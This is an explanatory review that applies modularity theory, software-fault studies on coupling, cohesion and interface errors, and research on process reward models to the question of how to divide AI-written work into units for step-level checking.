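Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark based the theory in their book *Design Rules* (2000) on the design structure matrix (Baldwin, 2007, *Where do transactions come from?*). The matrix lists the same tasks or decisions down the side and along the top. A mark in a cell means that the item in that row depends on the item in that column.

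Suppose an AI agent reads a file of orders and reports the sales for each month. It performs five tasks in this order:

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Read the dates** | – | | | | |
| **2. Read the amounts** | | – | | | |
| **3. Sort the orders into months** | × | | – | | |
| **4. Add up each month** | | × | × | – | |
| **5. Write the summary** | | × | | × | – |

Task 3 depends on task 1 to establish whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March. Tasks 4 and 5 depend on task 2 for the currency of the amounts. Task 4 also depends on whether task 3 left out orders without a date, and task 5 depends on whether the totals from task 4 include refunds.

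Dividing the tasks by time might put the two reading tasks in one unit and the other three in a second. Dividing them by decision might instead separate the tasks that deal with dates from those that deal with money.

| Division | Dependencies inside a unit | Dependencies between units |
|---|---|---|
| By time: {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} | 2 (4 on 3, 5 on 4) | 3 (3 on 1, 4 on 2, 5 on 2) |
| By decision: {1, 3} and {2, 4, 5} | 4 (3 on 1, 4 on 2, 5 on 2, 5 on 4) | 1 (4 on 3) |

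Both divisions have one unit of two tasks and one of three, so unit size cannot explain the difference. If task 1 writes 3 April as 03/04 and task 3 reads it as 4 March, the error occurs between units in the first division and within one unit in the second.

The second division puts tasks 1 and 3 in the same unit, although task 2 comes between them. A checker restricted to consecutive text could not judge that unit, but it could still judge task 3 with task 1 as context.

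The number of dependencies between units cannot be the only criterion, because it is always zero when the whole work is one unit. In this example, it rises to five when every task is its own unit. A designer must still decide how much a checker can reliably judge at once. The count also treats all dependencies as equally important, although confusing two currencies may do far more harm than leaving out one undated order.

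Baldwin used networks of tasks to explain where one company's work ends and another's begins. Boundaries between modules are "thin crossing points", where little passes between the two sides and what does pass is simple, so companies can define, measure and pay for goods more cheaply there. Baldwin recommends avoiding transactions where tasks exchange a lot of complicated information. A checker also has to establish what passes from one unit to the next, so a similar approach would put boundaries at thin crossing points and judge each densely connected area as a single unit.

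Designers can create a thin crossing point by fixing a decision in advance. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* distinguishes hidden modules, whose design decisions do not affect other modules, from visible modules. Visible modules contain design rules that the designers of hidden modules must follow for the modules to work together. In the sales example, one design rule could require the agent to write all dates as year-month-day, and another to write all amounts in euros. Tasks 1 and 3 would then depend on the date rule instead of on each other's choice of format, and tasks 2, 4 and 5 would likewise depend on the currency rule. A checker could test each task against the rules.

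Fixing a rule in advance excludes some good work, as fixing the bit at 0 does. A report that used dollars throughout would break the currency rule even if all its figures were correct. A mistake in a rule can also affect every task that follows the rule, even if each task passes its own check.

Building the matrix can be difficult because someone first has to find the dependencies, and participants may not realise which ones they rely on. Most organisations have never mapped the tasks and transfers in their workflows. In an interview on The Innovation Show podcast, Baldwin argued that companies should do this before deploying AI agents, and should treat the agents as modules in an architecture.

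### What carries over to checking

The main objection to using these criteria for oversight is that they were designed for other purposes. Parnas wanted programs that were easy to change, that several people could develop independently and that readers could understand one module at a time. Baldwin lists the traditional engineering reasons for modularity as managing complexity, allowing parallel work and creating future options. Few people will revise a reasoning trace, and the model may have written it in one go.

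Within software design, Sullivan, Griswold and colleagues (2001) also criticized the focus on change, arguing in *The Structure and Value of Modularity in Software Design* that it is imperfectly related to the goal of creating value in a particular context. They represented Parnas's index program with design structure matrices and estimated the value of its designs with methods from financial options theory. Their results nevertheless agreed with Parnas's conclusions.

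The dependencies that make a program hard to change also make it hard to check locally. If changing one module forces a change in another, the two have to agree on something, like the two bits that must be equal. Parnas's list of affected modules therefore also shows which modules a checker may need to see together, or which need an explicit agreement between them.

Checking was also among the original aims of modular programming. Parnas begins by quoting a 1970 textbook, according to which modular programming would let programmers test each module independently and trace errors to particular modules. Stevens and colleagues wanted fewer connections between modules, partly because errors spread along them. But dividing a program into modules was not enough to achieve this aim. Parnas observed that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular.

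Other parts of the theory apply less well to step-level oversight. Parnas advises hiding decisions that are likely to change, whereas a checker needs to find decisions that are likely to be wrong. For example, the number of metres in a mile will not change, but a model may still get it wrong.

Keeping interfaces as small as possible can also work against the checker, as with the bare number that `burn_impulse` returns. The checker needs an interface that states everything the two sides must agree on. Parnas considered it a design error that the Circular Shifter's specification fixed the order of the shifts, because this ruled out some otherwise good programs. But the specified order would give a checker one more property to test.

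These methods are also meant for designers who choose the modules before anyone writes the program, while a checker often receives finished work. Stevens and colleagues warn that an existing program is hard to divide without making it more complex, because its parts usually overlap and depend on each other in many ways. They list splitting up an existing program as one cause of coincidental cohesion. An AI system's work may therefore be easier to check if the system follows a modular plan from the start than if someone divides the work afterwards.

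The criteria also do little to reveal omissions. A design structure matrix has no row for a task that nobody included, and deleting a task can only reduce the number of dependencies between units. If the agent in the sales example never wrote its summary, the division by time would have two dependencies between units instead of three and would look better separated.

The original papers support these criteria mainly with reasoning and experience. Parnas used worked examples and a class project, while Stevens and colleagues drew on Constantine's observations of which programs were easiest to write and change. Neither paper counted faults, so whether strong coupling or weak cohesion predicts them is a question for later studies.

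## What studies of coupling, cohesion and interface faults found

Researchers later counted faults, mostly using programmers' software repair records. The earlier of these studies usually treated a single subroutine or function as a module, while later ones often used classes or files.

### Faults between modules

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, studied a program of about 90,000 lines for planning satellite missions, written mostly in FORTRAN. Programmers filled in a form when they changed the program, and the forms covered 33 months of coding, testing and maintenance. Basili and Perricone found 215 errors in 96 of the 370 modules they analysed, and sorted them into five classes:

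| Class | What was wrong | Errors | Errors in which something was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The use of something outside the module | 87 (39%) | 33 |
| Computation | The calculation of a value | 43 (19%) | 6 |
| Control | The path taken through the module | 36 (16%) | 22 |
| Data | The use of a data structure or variable | 31 (14%) | 4 |
| Initialization | The setting or resetting of data on entry or exit | 25 (11%) | 14 |

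The classes add up to 222 because some errors fitted more than one.

Their examples of interface errors are an incorrect call to a subroutine and an incorrect declaration of shared memory. In FORTRAN, each module that uses a block of shared memory has its own declaration of what the block contains. Suppose two modules declare the same block like this:

```fortran
C     In the first module
      COMMON /SHIP/ FORCE, WEIGHT

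C     In the second module
      COMMON /SHIP/ WEIGHT, FORCE
```

FORTRAN matches the two lists by position and ignores the names, so the second module reads the force as the weight. Each declaration is valid on its own, so a checker has to compare the two to find the fault.

Other researchers found a larger share of interface faults. *An Empirical Study of Software Interface Faults* (Perry and Evangelist, 1987) examined a large real-time system, one that has to respond within strict time limits. *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (Perry and Stieg, 1992) reports that the earlier study classified 68% of that system's faults as interface faults. Perry and Stieg then surveyed developers at the telephone company AT&T about one release of a system with at least a million lines of code. The developer responsible for repairing each design or coding fault assigned it one of 22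 types, and by this count 49% were interface faults.

All three studies used the same definition, so its wording cannot explain the difference between 39% and 68%. But researchers still had to decide which faults met it. Basili and Perricone warned that another analyst might have sorted their errors differently. Perry and Stieg treated six of the 22 fault types as faults within a module and the other 16 as interface faults, and called this division rough.

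Their published figures show how much this decision matters. The 16 interface types include error handling, resource allocation and the design and use of data structures, which together make up 8.2% of the faults. Basili and Perricone might have classed many of these as control, data or initialization faults. Excluding all of them lowers the interface share from 49% to 41%. The most common type, with 25% of the faults, is not counted as an interface type. It covers functions that were inadequate or needed changes "within the module or subsystem". A subsystem can contain many modules, so some of these faults may lie between modules. Counting all of them as interface faults would raise the share to 74%. Different sorting could therefore account for most of the gap between the studies, though nobody has re-sorted the original faults to check.

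The share of faults found at interfaces also depends on when counting starts. At AT&T, three to five people reviewed the code and programmers tested each unit before the company began tracking faults. Suppose programmers make 75 faults within modules and 25 at the interfaces between them. If the early checks catch 50 of the faults within modules and none of the interface faults, 25 of each remain, and the interface share rises from 25% to 50%. Basili and Perricone's records began during coding, so they may include more of the faults that such checks would have removed.

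Interface faults also took more effort to repair than other faults. They were 49% of the faults, but Perry and Stieg estimated that they took 56% of the total repair effort. The two groups were rated about equally hard to find, and the rating mainly reflected how easily a developer could reproduce the failure.

Counting repeated instances of the same mistake as one error, Basili and Perricone found that programmers could correct 89% of errors by changing a single module. They took this as a sign that the modules depended little on each other. But a checker may need to see two modules to detect a fault that programmers can repair by changing only one, as in the impulse program. The number of modules changed in a repair can therefore understate how much the checker needed to see.

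### Missing code

In Basili and Perricone's data, 35% of the errors were omissions, in which the programmer forgot to include something in a module. Omissions made up 45% of errors in new modules and 25% in modules adapted from earlier projects. Basili and Perricone suggest that the basic algorithms in the adapted modules were already correct and needed only some adjustment.

Most of these omissions were probably small. The study's examples include a line that reads `A = B` instead of `A = B + C` and a subroutine call that lacks a required parameter. A checker who knows the right formula can find the first error by reading one line, but finding the second requires the subroutine's parameter list. Both are easier to notice than an entire missing function.

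Omissions and interface errors overlap. Of the 79 omissions, 33 were also interface errors, more than in any other class. In new modules, 27 of the 50 interface errors were omissions. Many interface errors therefore arose because one module lacked something, even though both modules existed.

Sometimes the specification is incomplete too. Perry and Stieg asked developers for the underlying cause of each fault. The most common answer, given for 25% of the faults, was an incomplete or omitted design. Another 5% came from incomplete or omitted requirements. About 80% of the faults in this smaller group were interface faults. A checker who compares code with a written specification would miss such a fault if the specification has the same omission.

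A complete specification can also be wrong or misread. Basili and Perricone attributed 48% of errors to requirements or functional specifications that were incorrect or that programmers had misinterpreted. If a checker reads an ambiguous sentence the same way the programmer did, the code will seem correct to both.

### Module size and error rate

Basili and Perricone found that larger modules had fewer errors relative to their length, the opposite of what they expected. The last column of this table comes from their counts of modules with and without errors.

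| Executable lines in the module | Modules | Errors per 1,000 lines | Modules with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 258 | 16.0 | 19% |
| 51–100 | 70 | 12.6 | 36% |
| 101–150 | 26 | 12.4 | 50% |
| 151–200 | 13 | 7.6 | 54% |
| Over 200 | 3 | 6.4 | 67% |

A line of code was more likely to contain an error if it was in a small module than in a large one, although large modules were more likely to contain at least one error. The figures for the largest modules are unreliable because they come from only three modules.

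Basili and Perricone considered interface errors the most plausible explanation for why shorter modules had more errors per line. If each module has about the same number of interface errors whatever its length, shorter modules will have more of them per line. Suppose every module has an average of 0.5 interface errors, plus 5 other errors per 1,000 lines. A module of 50 lines then has 0.75 errors, or 15 per 1,000 lines. A module of 200 lines has 1.5 errors, or 7.5 per 1,000 lines. The assumed figures are invented, but the resulting rates are close to the observed ones.

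They offered other explanations. Programmers may have taken more care over large modules, or tests may have followed fewer of the possible paths through them and left more errors undiscovered. The large modules did contain many more decisions. Average cyclomatic complexity, the number of decisions plus one, was 60 for modules over 200 lines and 6 for those of up to 50.

The result is a reason to be careful with very small units, though it does not show that splitting a large module would create errors, because the small and large modules did different jobs. If each boundary brings its own chances for error, an author who writes the same work in smaller pieces will leave more of the errors between them. If a checker divides finished work more finely, the number of errors stays the same, but more of them may fall between units.

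### Measuring coupling and cohesion

Stevens and colleagues graded coupling and cohesion by judgement. To test whether either predicts faults, researchers needed numbers that a program could calculate. Many studied classes, which bundle data (attributes) with the functions that use it (methods).

Two common metrics come from a set that Chidamber and Kemerer developed. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, define them as follows:

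- Coupling between object classes (CBO) is the number of other classes to which a class is coupled. Two classes are coupled if the methods of either one use methods or attributes of the other.
- Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) is the number of pairs of methods that have no attributes in common, minus the number of pairs that do. A negative result becomes zero.

The following class calculates the amount of an invoice and arranges its delivery:

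```python
class Invoice:
    net: float
    table: TaxTable
    address: Address

    def tax(self):
        return self.net * self.table.rate()

    def total(self):
        return self.net + self.tax()

    def label(self):
        return self.address.as_text()

    def post(self, courier: Courier):
        courier.collect(self.address)
```

`Invoice` uses three other classes, `TaxTable`, `Address` and `Courier`. If no other class uses `Invoice`, its CBO is 3.

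The four methods form six pairs. `tax` and `total` both use `net`, while `label` and `post` both use `address`. The other four pairs share no attribute, so LCOM is 4 − 2 = 2. If a programmer moved `label` and `post` into a separate class for deliveries, both classes would have an LCOM of 0. In this case, the metric leads to a sensible split between money and delivery.

Neither metric measures whether the classes treat the data they exchange consistently. Suppose `rate` returns 20 to mean 20%, while `tax` is written to take 0.2. The tax on a net amount of 100 is then 2,000 instead of 20, but CBO is still 3 and LCOM is still 2. CBO also gives every connection the same weight, whether two classes exchange one number or share dozens of attributes. At best, the metrics can indicate where inconsistencies are more likely.

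### The dispute over class size

The first studies of whether these metrics predict faults had mixed results. According to the review by El Emam and colleagues, Briand and colleagues found that a class's odds of having a fault increased by a factor of 5.5 when CBO rose by one standard deviation in an industrial communications system. In programs written by students, the factor was 2.0. But researchers found no association between CBO and faults in three parts of a C++ system, two traffic simulators or a Java application. LCOM predicted faults in the industrial system but not in the students' programs.

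El Emam and colleagues suspected that many of the positive results were really due to size. A long class has more lines in which to make a mistake, and it also tends to use more other classes. They illustrated the problem with an invented set of 220 classes:

| | Strongly coupled classes: faulty / fault-free | Weakly coupled classes: faulty / fault-free | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classes | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
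| Small classes | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |
| All classes | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |

Among large classes, the odds of a fault are 10 to 1 whether coupling is strong or weak, and among small classes they are 1 to 10 either way. Combining the two groups still makes strong coupling look very harmful, because most of the large classes are strongly coupled.

They then analysed 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework that developers were reusing in commercial switching software. The failures users reported came from 192 faults in 70 of the classes. Before the researchers controlled for class size, an increase of one standard deviation in CBO was associated with 1.39 times the odds of a fault, and the same increase in LCOM with 1.33 times the odds. When they added lines of code to the model, these odds ratios fell to 1.02 and 1.11, and neither was statistically significant. Three other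 metrics also lost their associations with faults, while size remained significant in every model.

They concluded that earlier studies might have shown little beyond the fact that large classes have more faults. They also doubted the programming guidelines based on those studies. However, the analysis covered only 174 classes from one framework, so it could have missed a modest effect of coupling.

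Evanco (2003) responded to their 2001 paper in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size …"*, and argued that class size does not qualify as a confounding variable. A confounder has to come causally before the variable whose effect it distorts, but developers cannot measure a class's size any earlier than they can measure many of the metrics.

Suppose a designer decides that a class must exchange data with five others. The programmer then has to write extra code to convert formats and handle missing replies, and makes mistakes in that code. Coupling has caused these faults by making the class longer, so a comparison between classes of equal length would hide this effect. Evanco also warned that adding size to models that relate coupling to faults can make them internally inconsistent.

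The order in which two things can be measured does not show which caused the other, though. A class's job exists before anyone designs the class, and a large job may require both many lines and many connections. If so, neither length nor coupling causes the other, and comparing classes of equal length would roughly control for the size of the job.

In *Does class size matter?*, Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021) returned to the question with 23 Java systems, including parts of the Eclipse programming tools and 6 industrial systems. Of the 11,444 classes in these systems, 29% had at least one recorded defect. The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the association between a metric such as CBO and defects runs through class size. They first tested whether the metric predicted defects and whether it predicted size, then put the metric and size into the same model.

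Size consistently had a significant mediating effect only for CBO. For most of the other metrics, including LCOM, the result varied from system to system. Tahir and colleagues therefore recommend testing the effect of size in each dataset before deciding whether to control for it.

Their result for CBO fits both sides of the dispute. The method assumes that coupling affects size, as in the example of the five connections, but the same statistical pattern could appear if large jobs caused both coupling and length. Tahir and colleagues treat what earlier researchers called confounding as mediation.

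A developer who only wants to know which classes most need checking can use coupling or size as a warning sign without resolving this dispute, and size is easier to measure. But a developer who plans to divide the work differently needs to know whether coupling itself causes faults. If large jobs cause both coupling and faults, moving the boundaries between units may reduce coupling without reducing faults.

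### Files that change together

CBO counts connections that appear in the code, which help predict failures in some systems. In *Using Software Dependencies and Churn Metrics to Predict Field Failures*, Nagappan and Ball examined 2,075 compiled files from Microsoft's Windows Server 2003. They used the dependencies between these files, together with the amount of recent change in the code, to predict failures after release.

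Two files can also depend on each other even if neither calls or mentions the other. Suppose one file exports customer records as lines of text, each with a name, a city and a telephone number. Another file reads these lines and treats the third item as the telephone number. When programmers change the exporter, they usually have to change the importer too. If someone adds a postcode after the city and forgets to update the importer, it will store postcodes as telephone numbers.

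Researchers can detect such a link from the history of changes. If programmers changed the exporter ten times and the importer along with it eight of those times, the two files probably depend on each other. This kind of link is called a logical dependency, while a visible reference, such as a function call, is a syntactic dependency.

*Software Dependencies, Work Dependencies, and Their Impact on Failures* (Cataldo, Mockus and colleagues, 2009) compared syntactic and logical dependencies in projects from two companies, covering a total of eight years of development by 154 developers. It also measured work dependencies, which arise from the way developers' tasks are connected. The outcome was whether customers reported defects. More dependencies of any kind went with more faults, but logical dependencies explained most of the variation. The workflow between developers also had more effect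 than syntactic dependencies.

Cataldo and colleagues explain that customers' problems often arise when developers violate a dependency they have not recognised. A developer can see from a function call that another file exists, but the exporter contains no reference to the importer. They suggest that reorganising software around its logical dependencies could reduce defects.

Developers may also overlook dependencies because a design looks modular. Cataldo and Herbsleb (2013), in *Coordination Breakdowns and Their Impact on Development Productivity and Software Failures*, cite several researchers who observed that modular designs led teams to assume too much independence, and that the teams then had more trouble combining their work.

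Their own study covered a data storage system with about 5 million lines of code and a car system with about 7 million. They worked out which developers needed to coordinate and compared this with the coordination that took place. Larger gaps between the two were associated with more software failures in both projects, even though the car project had a much more mature product and development process. Each component in both projects belonged to a single team, so a clear division of responsibility did not remove the need to coordinate.

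The dependencies that matter may not appear in the text a step-level checker reads. A checker of the exporter could follow every function call in the file and never find the importer. A larger view may not help unless it includes the right file. A developer could use the project's history to choose what else the checker sees. When an AI agent changes the exporter, for example, the checker would also receive the files that programmers have most often changed with it. The unit being checked would still be one file or one change.

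This method works only for code with a change history. A whole program that an AI system has just written has no earlier changes from which to infer hidden links, so the system would have to record those links as it writes, for example by noting in both files that they rely on the same order of items. A checker could then compare the notes with the code, but it would miss any dependency the system did not note.

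### From fault records to checkers

All these studies measured where faults occurred in human-written software, not whether a checker with a particular view would have found them. Although 39% or 68% of faults lay between modules, a local checker would not necessarily miss the same percentage.

Some interface faults are easy to find if the checker sees a little more code. To notice that a call passes two values to a function that needs three, a checker needs only the call and the first line of the function. Finding the mismatch between the exporter and importer requires knowledge of both files. Basili and Perricone's definition would probably cover both cases, so the share of faults that are interface faults does not show how much more a checker would have to see.

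Someone who can see a whole module can also miss a fault within it. About half of the faults in Perry and Stieg's survey were within one module, although reviewers had already read the code. Developers attributed many of these faults to ambiguous designs or to information they had not known they needed. Other faults were simple mistakes, such as confusing `=` with `==` in C, and a better checker might have caught those without seeing anything beyond the module.

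The proportions could be different in AI-written code. In a large company, two teams may write the two sides of an interface months apart, without knowing each other's assumptions. An AI model that writes both sides in one session could avoid some of these disagreements. It could also make the same wrong assumption on both sides, so that the modules are consistent with each other but don't do what the user requested. Researchers can calculate CBO and LCOM for AI-written code too, but they would need to retest any link between either metric and faults in human-written code before anyone used it to decide which AI-written classes to check.

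Experiments can test checkers more directly than repair records can. *A Controlled Experiment Measuring the Effect of Procedure Argument Type Checking* (1996) examined how well automatic type checking between modules detects programming errors, especially interface errors. This checking compares the types of the values passed in a call with the types the called function expects. A similar experiment on step-level oversight could give checkers the same AI-written program with known faults and vary only the unit or only the view. The difference in the faults they found would measure the effect of that choice.

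## Tokens and reasoning steps as units

A language model writes one token at a time, so a token is the smallest part of its output that an overseer can judge. A reasoning step is longer and has no natural length, so someone has to decide where each one ends. Researchers have tested both units mainly on mathematics, where a program can compare the final answer with a reference answer.

### Rewards for single tokens

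Many training methods reward every token without judging any of them. One is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several solutions to the same problem. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PDCR*, set out the calculation. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, and each solution then receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

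Training makes a solution's tokens more likely if the solution's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose one of four solutions is right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Every token in the right solution receives the 1.73 advantage, including the tokens of any false line.

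To measure how often this happens, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, took 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Another language model judged each step in light of the steps before it. Their counts cover 997 of the solutions:

| Final answer | Verdicts on the steps | Solutions | Steps | Wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | All correct | 194 | 1,012 | 0 |
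| Right | At least one wrong | 194 | 916 | 350 |
| Wrong | All correct | 18 | 101 | 0 |
| Wrong | At least one wrong | 591 | 3,151 | 1,630 |

Half of the solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step, and 18.2% of all steps in right-answer solutions were wrong. In wrong-answer solutions, 49.9% of the steps were correct, but an outcome reward would discourage them along with the rest. The judge was a language model, so some of these verdicts will be mistaken, which may explain some of the 18 solutions in which every step passed but the answer was wrong. Others may contain omissions or faults that span several steps.

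Xie and colleagues then trained models with a checklist for each problem. In one method, a language model tied each checklist item to a particular step, and only that step's tokens received the reward. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5% with this method and 69.0% when the checklist produced one score for the whole solution. The two methods also combined the checklist score with the outcome reward differently, but a separate test suggested that this accounted for only about half a percentage point of the gap.

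Outcomes alone can also yield a different reward for each token. ImplicitPRM, a method that *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses as a baseline, trains a model on whole solutions labelled right or wrong. A solution's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability the trained model gives the text to the probability a reference model gives it. The score is a sum with one term per token, so each term can serve as that token's reward. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the term is log 3, or about 1.1.

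Training compares only the total of the token rewards with a label. If two tokens have rewards of 1 and 2, swapping the rewards leaves the total unchanged and fits the label equally well. Other solutions that contain the same tokens may narrow the possibilities, but no label identifies a wrong token. Such rewards assign credit, meaning they divide responsibility for an outcome among the parts, but they do not show that any part is correct.

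The same is true of rewards based on confidence. In the method that Yoon and colleagues build on, a step's reward is the change it causes in the log of the probability the model gives the reference answer. A step that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.4 gets a reward of 0.69, and one that lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1 gets −1.39. A false step can therefore be rewarded if it happens to lead towards the right answer, and a true step that repeats an earlier one gets almost no reward.

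These rewards also depend on which steps the method compares, although whether a step is true does not. For questions about images, Yoon and colleagues found that about 31% of steps extracted information from the image, while the rest reasoned about it. Comparing all steps together distorted the rewards for extraction steps, so they compared each step only with others of its kind.

Token-level error detection works best when particular words are wrong. If a solution relies on "Velikan's theorem", which doesn't exist, a detector with access to a reliable list of theorems could flag the name as soon as the model writes it. In "2 × 7 = 15", the detector needs the rest of the line to identify 15 as the wrong token. In "so 3 is the only solution", the word "only" may be wrong, and the detector may need the whole solution to check it. The unit is about the same size in all three examples, but the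 amount of context the detector needs increases. If a solution omits a case it should have considered, there is no token to flag.

### Where to cut a reasoning trace

Line breaks are the simplest rule for dividing a trace into steps. Some researchers use every new line, as Lightman and colleagues did, and others use blank lines. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, point out that blank lines often separate a sentence from the equation it introduces:

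```
Dividing both sides by x, we get:

x = 3
```

The rule turns this into two steps, one without a result and one without a reason. It can also produce very small steps. For most open models that reason at length before answering, a solution has more than 150 steps of about 30 tokens each.

Another rule cuts where the model was undecided about the next token. Entropy measures this indecision:

entropy = −Σ p log p

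The sum covers all possible next tokens, and p is the probability of each. If two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. High entropy often occurs at words such as "however" and "wait", where the reasoning may change direction.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) splits a response at its five highest-entropy tokens, skipping any that come fewer than ten tokens after the previous cut. This gives at most six segments. A process reward model scores each segment from 0 to 1, and the method subtracts 0.5 from the score and divides by 0.289. Every token in a segment scored 0.9 therefore receives 1.38, plus an amount that depends on the final answer.

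They also tested other places to cut, using the same process reward model and a similar number of segments. After training, the accuracy of a small model on problems from the MATH dataset was:

| Where the cuts fell | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.4% |
| At equal intervals | 29.8% |
| At entropy spikes | 64.4% |
| No cuts (GRPO, outcome reward only) | 61.2% |

Ding and colleagues suggest that arbitrary cuts put correct and incorrect reasoning in the same segment, so any reward for that segment is partly misplaced. But the model had reached 49.8% before this training, when its prompt included four worked examples. Training with random cuts made it much worse, which suggests that training had collapsed. The process reward model may have contributed if it had been trained on complete steps and scored fragments unreliably. The experiment shows that the position of the cuts can greatly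 affect training, but it did not measure whether their position affects how many faults a checker finds.

Cutting by model confidence is similar, with a new step beginning where the model gave a low probability to the token it wrote. Zheng and colleagues' AdaptiveStep method adjusts step length according to confidence. Both rules tend to cut where the model could easily have continued differently, which often marks a choice. But a model can make a mistake with high confidence, and neither rule would then put a boundary near it. Both rules also cut by order of processing, so a decision and its later consequences can end up in different steps.

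In self-segmentation, the model learns to mark its own steps. Under the rules Xiong and colleagues used, each step must have a single purpose and an unbroken line of reasoning, and a new step must begin when the work enters a new phase. This is close to what Stevens and colleagues called functional cohesion. To teach the rules, Xiong and colleagues collected correct solutions, asked a larger model to insert boundaries without changing the text, and trained a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters on the results. The smaller model's average fell from 9.6 steps per solution to 6.0, and its accuracy hardly changed.

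They labelled the steps using rollouts, which means having the model finish a partial solution many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. One rule accepts a step if at least one of 16 attempts from that point succeeds. Another accepts it if the success rate after the step is more than a set fraction, such as 0.8, of the rate before it. A step that lowers the success rate from 60% to 30% passes the first rule but fails the second, because the rate after it is only 0.5 of the rate before.

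To see whether the boundaries mattered, they trained checkers on both kinds of step and tested them on ProcessBench. This benchmark contains 3,400 solutions, mostly to problems from other mathematics benchmarks. Human experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or confirmed that every step was correct. The score is the harmonic mean of a checker's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. A checker that accepts every solution scores 0, and one that correctly judges 50% of faulty solutions and 90% of sound ones scores 64.

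| How the checker learned | Labelling rule | Cuts at blank lines | Self-segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on fixed examples | Any success | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Fine-tuning on fixed examples | Change in success rate | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a written analysis before each verdict | Any success | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a written analysis before each verdict | Change in success rate | 31.0 | 36.2 |

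Better boundaries helped only the checkers trained by reinforcement learning, by 4 to 5 points. Experts had already labelled the benchmark's steps, so the gain probably came from training on better units. The comparison does not isolate the effect of unit size, because changing the boundaries also changed the rollout labels and cut the training steps from about 5.5 million to 3.5 million. The training method had a larger effect. With self-segmented steps and labels based on the change in success rate, reinforcement learning raised the score from 24.1 to 36.2, and from 35.7 to 60.5 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

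Developers can also merge steps after the model has written them. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, do this because adjacent steps often repeat each other. They merge each window of neighbouring steps into one and give it the label of the last step in it. They then train a process reward model on the largest windows first and on single steps last.

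This labelling rule can hide an error. In one of the paper's examples, steps 4 and 7 of a seven-step solution are wrong. With windows of three, steps 4 to 6 merge into one step, which is labelled correct because step 6 is correct. The rule makes sense if the model has recovered by step 6, but the merged label doesn't record the mistake in step 4.

When the process reward model chose the best of several solutions, adding merged pairs to its training data raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 points, depending on the training method and the test. Windows of two or three generally worked best. With windows of four, one method did worse on one of the two tests than it did without merging. These results do not isolate the effect of granularity either, because Hu and colleagues added the merged pairs without removing the original steps, so the model also trained on more examples.

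### From step labels to the first error

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. When choosing solutions to label, they preferred those with a wrong answer but a high score from their latest process reward model, because that model had to be mistaken about at least one step. The dataset therefore contains many persuasive errors, and the share of wrong steps in it does not measure how often models make mistakes.

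"Let's Verify Step by Step" gives two reasons for using labels only up to the first wrong step. The first is that this keeps the comparison with outcome supervision simple. Both kinds of supervision convey that every step of a correct solution is correct, and process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake in an incorrect one. The second is that it keeps the cost of human labelling similar, since a person who judges a solution without knowing the answer has to find its first mistake anyway.

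At test time, the process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems. An outcome reward model reached 72.4%, and taking the most common answer reached 69.6%. The two reward models were trained on different data, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where both models were trained on the same solutions.

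*The Weakest Link Tells It All* instead labels every prefix, meaning the solution up to a given step. Since an error makes all later prefixes wrong too, the labels of a five-step solution might be:

correct, correct, correct, wrong, wrong

All the information is in the position of the change, so the task becomes finding the first error.

Prefix labels create a problem for training on outcomes because the last prefix has the same label as the whole solution. In preliminary experiments, a model trained to match its highest error estimate to the outcome soon made useful predictions only at the last step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* avoids this by using a weighted average of the estimates for all prefixes. Prefixes with higher error estimates receive more weight, but every prefix receives some.

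### One equation and three views

Consider the problem of finding every x for which x² = 3x. The following solution shows how much the view matters when the unit is a step.

1. We need every x for which x² = 3x.
2. Assume that x is not 0.
3. Dividing both sides by x gives x = 3.
4. So 3 is the only solution.

The conclusion is false, because 0 is also a solution. The unit in every row of this table is step 4:

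| View | What the checker sees besides step 4 | Justified verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Previous step alone | Step 3 | Pass, because something earlier may have ruled out 0 |
| All earlier steps | Steps 1 to 3 | Fail, because step 1 asks for every x and no step considers 0 |
| Marked premises | Step 4 relies on step 3, which relies on steps 1 and 2 | Fail, because the conclusion still depends on the assumption that x is not 0 |

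If the problem had asked only for positive solutions, steps 3 and 4 could have been the same and the conclusion would have been right. A checker given only those two steps cannot reject the faulty solution without also rejecting the correct one. It could reject the division by x, but it would then reject many valid solutions that had already handled the case x = 0.

The other two views both contain the assumption in step 2. A checker given all earlier steps still has to notice that the assumption matters, which may be difficult if it is a hundred steps back. Marked premises put the assumption next to the conclusion, but only if the marks lead all the way back to step 2. If they stopped at step 3, the checker would see no more than in the first row.

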